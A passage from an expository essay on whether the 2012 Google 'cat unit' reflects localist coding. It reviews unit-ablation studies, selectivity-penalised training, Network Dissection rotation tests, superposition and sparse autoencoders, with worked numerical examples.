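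## Whether the network relied on single units

The network only had to rebuild images, not identify anything in them. It did this without using the cat unit's activation, so silencing the unit after training would have changed no other value in the network. This counts against the last claim in the localist argument, that the network identifies cats through the cat unit.

The claim makes more sense for the version that the team trained to name ImageNet pictures. There, the classifier for each category calculated a weighted sum of the last layer's activations y:

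s = c + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

A higher sum s meant that the picture was more likely to belong to the category. If the classifier for a breed of cat had put nearly all its weight on one unit, the localist claim would have been nearly true for this version. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* does not report the weights or any results from silencing a unit.

The team also didn't compare the cat unit with a combination of units trained to separate the cat portraits from the distractors. A combination can always do at least as well on its training pictures, because it can copy the cat unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero. Its advantage over the cat unit on new pictures would have shown how much information about cats the other units added.

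The closest thing to this experiment is in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained a car classifier on the last-layer activations of the Google network, without changing the network itself. They wanted to show that alterations almost invisible to people could make the classifier miss a car it had recognised. Their result shows that the last layer contained usable information about cars, a category the 2012 team had not tested. But they don't report the classifier's accuracy or compare it with the best single unit, so it is unknown whether one unit held most of that information.

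### A cat detector that responds to dogs

A unit can score perfectly on a test like Google's without being enough to identify cats, as an invented example shows. Suppose cats raise the activations of two units, A and B, while dogs raise A and lower B. Bright pictures also add 2 to A and subtract 2 from B, and dark pictures do the reverse. Neutral pictures show things like chairs.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
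|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cat | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Dark cat | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Bright dog | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| Dark dog | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Bright neutral picture | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Dark neutral picture | −2 | 2 | 0 |

If the test contains only cats and neutral pictures, a threshold of 2.5 on unit A sorts every picture correctly. If 35 per cent of the pictures are cats, and equal numbers are bright and dark, unit B sorts at most 82 per cent of them correctly. A search for the best unit would pick A, which would look like a perfect cat detector.

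Now suppose the test contains equal numbers of cats and dogs. Unit A does no better than guessing, because its activations are the same for both animals. Unit B gets 75 per cent right at best, because a dark dog activates it more than a bright cat does. Adding the two activations cancels the effects of brightness, so the sum separates cats from everything else, even though only B responds differently to cats and dogs.

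The Google test was much closer to telling cats from chairs than to telling cats from dogs, so it could not have revealed an arrangement like this one.

Ablation can mislead here as well. Suppose the network answers "cat" when A + B is above 5. If a researcher silences unit A by setting it to 0, the sum never exceeds 3 and the network misses every cat. A can't tell a cat from a dog, but this result could make it look like the cat unit. If the researcher silences B instead, the network answers "cat" to all bright cats and all bright dogs. The researcher has to silence each unit in turn and look at which mistakes appear to find out what each one contributes.

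### Silencing units one at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether networks depend on their selective units in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They used three networks trained with labels: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. For each unit (a whole feature map in the two larger networks), they calculated the same selectivity index that was misleadingly high, at 0.92, for the butterfly unit. They then held the unit's activation at zero and measured how much the network's error on test pictures increased.

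If networks relied on their selective units, silencing those units should have done the most damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. In the ImageNet network, silencing selective units did no more damage than silencing others.

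Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that do well on new pictures depend less on any small group of units. They trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. As the researchers silenced more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers also compared 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures. The five that did best on new pictures withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

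The group cites the Google paper among the studies that drew attention to selective units, and warns that analysing such units or computing their preferred stimuli "may be misleading". But the group measured selectivity only for the categories that the networks had to name, and it notes that units selective for other features, such as textures or object parts, might matter more.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that average accuracy over all categories hides what a single unit does. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of place, then silenced a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over 365 categories, those two losses amount to (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points.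 Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy for at least one category by more than 10 points when silenced.

The largest of 365 losses will often look impressive by chance, since each category had only 200 test pictures. The group therefore repeated the test on random combinations of units, where chance would have the same effect. Silencing a combination did less damage to its worst-hit category than silencing a single unit did. The worst-hit categories also fit what the unit responded to. When the group silenced a unit that responded to wheels, for example, the worst-hit categories were things with wheels.

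Zhou and colleagues confirmed the Morcos group's result that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they also found that it reduced accuracy more in the worst-hit category. Both results can be true, and the groups differ mainly over which loss matters. Gale and colleagues suggest that conflicting conclusions about selective units may come from different measures of selectivity, but that can't explain this disagreement because both groups used the same index.

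The localist claim is about how a network identifies cats, so the relevant measure is the drop in accuracy on the category itself. Even by this measure, the place network did not have one dedicated unit per category. The bed unit helped with several kinds of room, and each kind of place depended on several units. Zhou and colleagues silenced units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given category. Accuracy averaged about 50 per cent at the start. On average, silencing five of the layer's 256 units lowered it by about 28 percentage points, and silencing ten lowered it by more than 40. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

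This falls between one unit per category and a pattern spread evenly over the layer. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes it as a network breaking scene recognition down into visual concepts that matter for each scene. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most categories, some only for particular ones and some not at all.

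### Training a network to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that silencing single units can't settle the matter. If two units carry the same information about cats, silencing either one may not impair performance, even though the network needs that information. If silencing a unit does impair performance, this shows only that the network came to depend on that unit during training, when it might have learned to manage without it.

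They therefore changed the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and with α = 0 the network trains normally. They trained 20 networks for each setting from different random starting weights. The calculation excluded the output units, which have to be selective for categories.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a normally trained 18-layer network had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57 per cent of test images correctly. When the penalty reduced selectivity to 0.22, accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, a third of the normal level, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy fell only when selectivity was below about 0.10. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 did not improve with lower selectivity, but it lost only about 2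 per cent in accuracy when selectivity was close to zero.

Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, even with the smallest reward tested. With a large reward, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for classifying images.

The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of them. To check this, the researchers searched for the weighted combinations of units that were most selective for categories. In most of the network, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not just moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations changed very little. In such late layers, single units can apparently become less selective while a suitable combination of them still separates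 the categories about as well as before. This is relevant to the cat unit, which was also in its network's last layer.

The experiment is compatible with the bed unit result. Zhou and colleagues showed that a normally trained network used some selective units, while Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can do as well or better with less selectivity on average. Average selectivity can also fall sharply while a few very selective units remain. A network's reliance on such units may change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that silencing them does more damage early in training than later.

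All these networks learned from labels, and Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results may not extend beyond convolutional networks trained to classify images. Their results still undermine one general argument for the localist claim, that a network with selective units must rely on them.

### Single units against random directions

If a network can use combinations of units, there may be nothing special about the units themselves. A combination is a direction in the space of activations, calculated as

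v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + … + vₙyₙ

where y₁ to yₙ are the activations and v₁ to vₙ are the weights that define the direction. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions, which are combinations of units with randomly drawn weights, in a handwritten-digit network and in AlexNet. For each unit and direction, they displayed the images that produced the highest values. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. For instance, the top images for one direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. The group concluded that information about an image's content is in the space of activations as a whole, rather than in individual units.

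The evidence for this was weak. The researchers judged the displays by eye, and showing only a few top images makes even a poor detector look good, as it did in the 2012 displays. Similar images also tend to produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the top images for almost any direction will resemble one another.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this visual judgement with a measurement. They collected pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, and compared these with the regions labelled for each of about 1,200 concepts. The score was the area the two regions shared, divided by the total area they covered. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 8, the score is 8/192, or 4.2 per cent.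 A unit counted as a detector if its score for some concept was above 4 per cent. Gale's group later showed with bus detectors that this standard is lenient.

The group then took an AlexNet trained to recognise places and rotated the activations of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. A rotation replaces each unit with a combination of all of them, without losing any information. In the example with units A and B, rotating by 45 degrees gives one new unit equal to (A + B)/√2, which is 4.2 for cats, 2.8 for dogs and 0 for neutral pictures. The other new unit is (A − B)/√2. A later layer can reverse the rotation exactly, so the network's answers need not change.

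In that example, the rotation creates a cat detector where there was none before. If concepts had no tendency to line up with units, random rotations of a real network should create about as many detectors as they destroy. Instead, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and it fell gradually as the researchers turned the activations further from their original position. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant loss in two versions of AlexNet, and shows that single units matched most concepts better than the best combinations from a random rotation.

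This is good evidence that units were special in these networks, and stronger evidence than the earlier displays. But random directions are a weak baseline, because a 256-dimensional space has infinitely many directions and a random rotation tries only 256 of them. The test doesn't show that a unit would detect a concept better than a direction trained to detect it, which is the comparison missing from the 2012 paper.

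A network can also have fewer concept detectors without being less accurate. Bau and colleagues trained a version of the place network with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training. This version classified 50.5 per cent of places correctly, compared with about 50.0 for the ordinary version, but far fewer of its units detected concepts. The researchers suspect the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the activations.

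They also examined networks trained without labels, on tasks such as colouring black-and-white pictures or putting video frames in order. These networks had many detectors for textures but relatively few for objects. None of them was the Google network or shared its training objective, so the rotation test doesn't show whether that network's units were special too.

### Why the 2012 objective might favour single units

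The formula for the Google network's training objective gives some reason to expect that its units were special, but the team did not make this argument or test it.

The reconstruction term doesn't favour single units. Rotating a stage's filter responses leaves the rebuilt input unchanged, because the decoding weights can reverse the rotation. The sparsity penalty does change, because it adds up the outputs of individual pools. Suppose an image produces outputs of 5 and 0 in two pools, and the 5 comes from one active filter. Their contribution to the penalty is 0.1 × (5 + 0) = 0.5. A rotation that spreads the response over both pools might change the outputs to 3 and 4. The total length is still √(3² + 4²) = 5, but the contribution rises to 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. The penalty therefore favours putting features that occur often in the images on single pools.

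The penalty applies no such pressure within a pool, but it does favour units whose activation comes from a whole pool, as the cat unit's did.

The objective doesn't favour a single unit per category, so it gives no reason to expect "cat" to be one of the features that line up with units. Randomly rotating the Google network's pools and searching again for the best cat unit would have tested whether the original unit was special. If the best score had stayed near 75 per cent, the original unit would have been no better than many other directions in activation space.

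### More features than units

Even among special units, many respond to several unrelated things, like the maypole and chainsaw unit that Gale's group found. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes another in AlexNet, whose computed image blended a yellow dog with a bathtub, often regardless of the starting image.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes the common explanation that networks spread features over many units and store more features than they have units. Storing more features than units is called superposition. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, so it could store only two features if each needed a direction at right angles to all the others. It can store more if the directions can interfere slightly with one another.

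Take three features in a layer of two units:

- a cat adds (0.5, 0.87);
- a bathtub adds (0.5, −0.87);
- a car adds (−1, 0).

The first unit rises equally for cats and bathtubs, so it is polysemantic. But a later layer can still identify the cat by measuring the activations along the cat's direction. It multiplies the first unit's activation by 0.5 and the second's by 0.87, then adds the results. A picture of a cat gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, while a bathtub or a car gives about −0.5. If the later layer sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, it responds only to the cat of the three.

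Features interfere with each other when several are present at once. A cat in a bathtub produces (1, 0), which gives only 0.5 each for the cat and the bathtub. If a car appears as well, the three features cancel out and both units go to zero. This is a version of the superposition catastrophe that Bowers used to explain localist units. Superposition can still work if few features appear together, and most photographs contain only a small fraction of the things a network could recognise.

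If the Google network stored features in superposition, its best cat unit may have responded to a few unrelated things as well as to cats. Those things would be among its false alarms, but a unit that responded to furry faces would also have false alarms. Nobody can tell the two possibilities apart without knowing which photographs caused the false alarms.

### Recovering directions with sparse autoencoders

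If features lie along directions rather than on single units, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. Many now use sparse autoencoders, which work on the same principle as each stage of the Google network: they rebuild their input with few active elements. The input to these autoencoders is the activations of another, already trained network.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives the formula for the rebuilt activations:

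x̂ = b + f₁(x)n₁ + f₂(x)n₂ + …

In this formula, x is the list of activations that an image produces, and x̂ is the autoencoder's approximation of that list. Each n is a direction of length one, each f(x) is the strength of one feature in the image, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions and the rule that calculates the strengths so that x̂ is close to x while most strengths are zero. In the example of three features, a successful sparse autoencoder would learn the directions for cat, bathtub and car. It would rebuild the activations for a cat, (0.5, 0.87), as 1 times the cat direction and 0 times the other two.

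To undo superposition, the autoencoder needs more features than the layer has units. It can find the right directions only if features are rarely active together, because otherwise many sets of directions would rebuild the activations equally well. The CLIP study traces this assumption to Olshausen and Field, whose 1996 experiment with natural images also influenced the Google network.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares features found this way with the original units of image networks such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. It gives a unit a high monosemanticity score when the images that activate it are very similar, as measured with a separate image network. Sparse autoencoders with more features and fewer of them active at a time produced more high-scoring features. The pattern was very similar when the researchers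 used a different network to measure similarity.

Some of this gain could come from having more candidates, because an autoencoder with 16 times as many features as the layer has units has 16 times as many chances to include a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore also plotted scores relative to the number of features, which makes it easier to see whether the proportion of high-scoring features rises too.

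A high score is not evidence that a feature would pass the strict localist test that the cat unit failed. Suppose a feature responds to one cat portrait in ten and to nothing else. It would score highly because the images that activate it are all alike, even though it misses the rest of the cats. It would have been right 68 per cent of the time on the Google test, less often than the cat unit. To judge whether recovered features detect cats better than the cat unit did, researchers would need their hit and false-alarm rates on cats, similar animals and other pictures.

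The Google team compared its units with those in the same network before training, and features recovered by a sparse autoencoder also need this control. Untrained networks can contain weakly selective units, and the autoencoder is itself trained. If it found equally selective cat features in a network with random weights, their selectivity would not be evidence that the original network had learned about cats.

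A recovered cat feature would have its own unit in the autoencoder, but in the original network it could be a pattern spread over hundreds of units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. The code would then be localist in the autoencoder and distributed in the original network. Ablation could again test whether the original network uses the pattern to identify cats, this time by removing the pattern's direction from the activations and checking which answers change.
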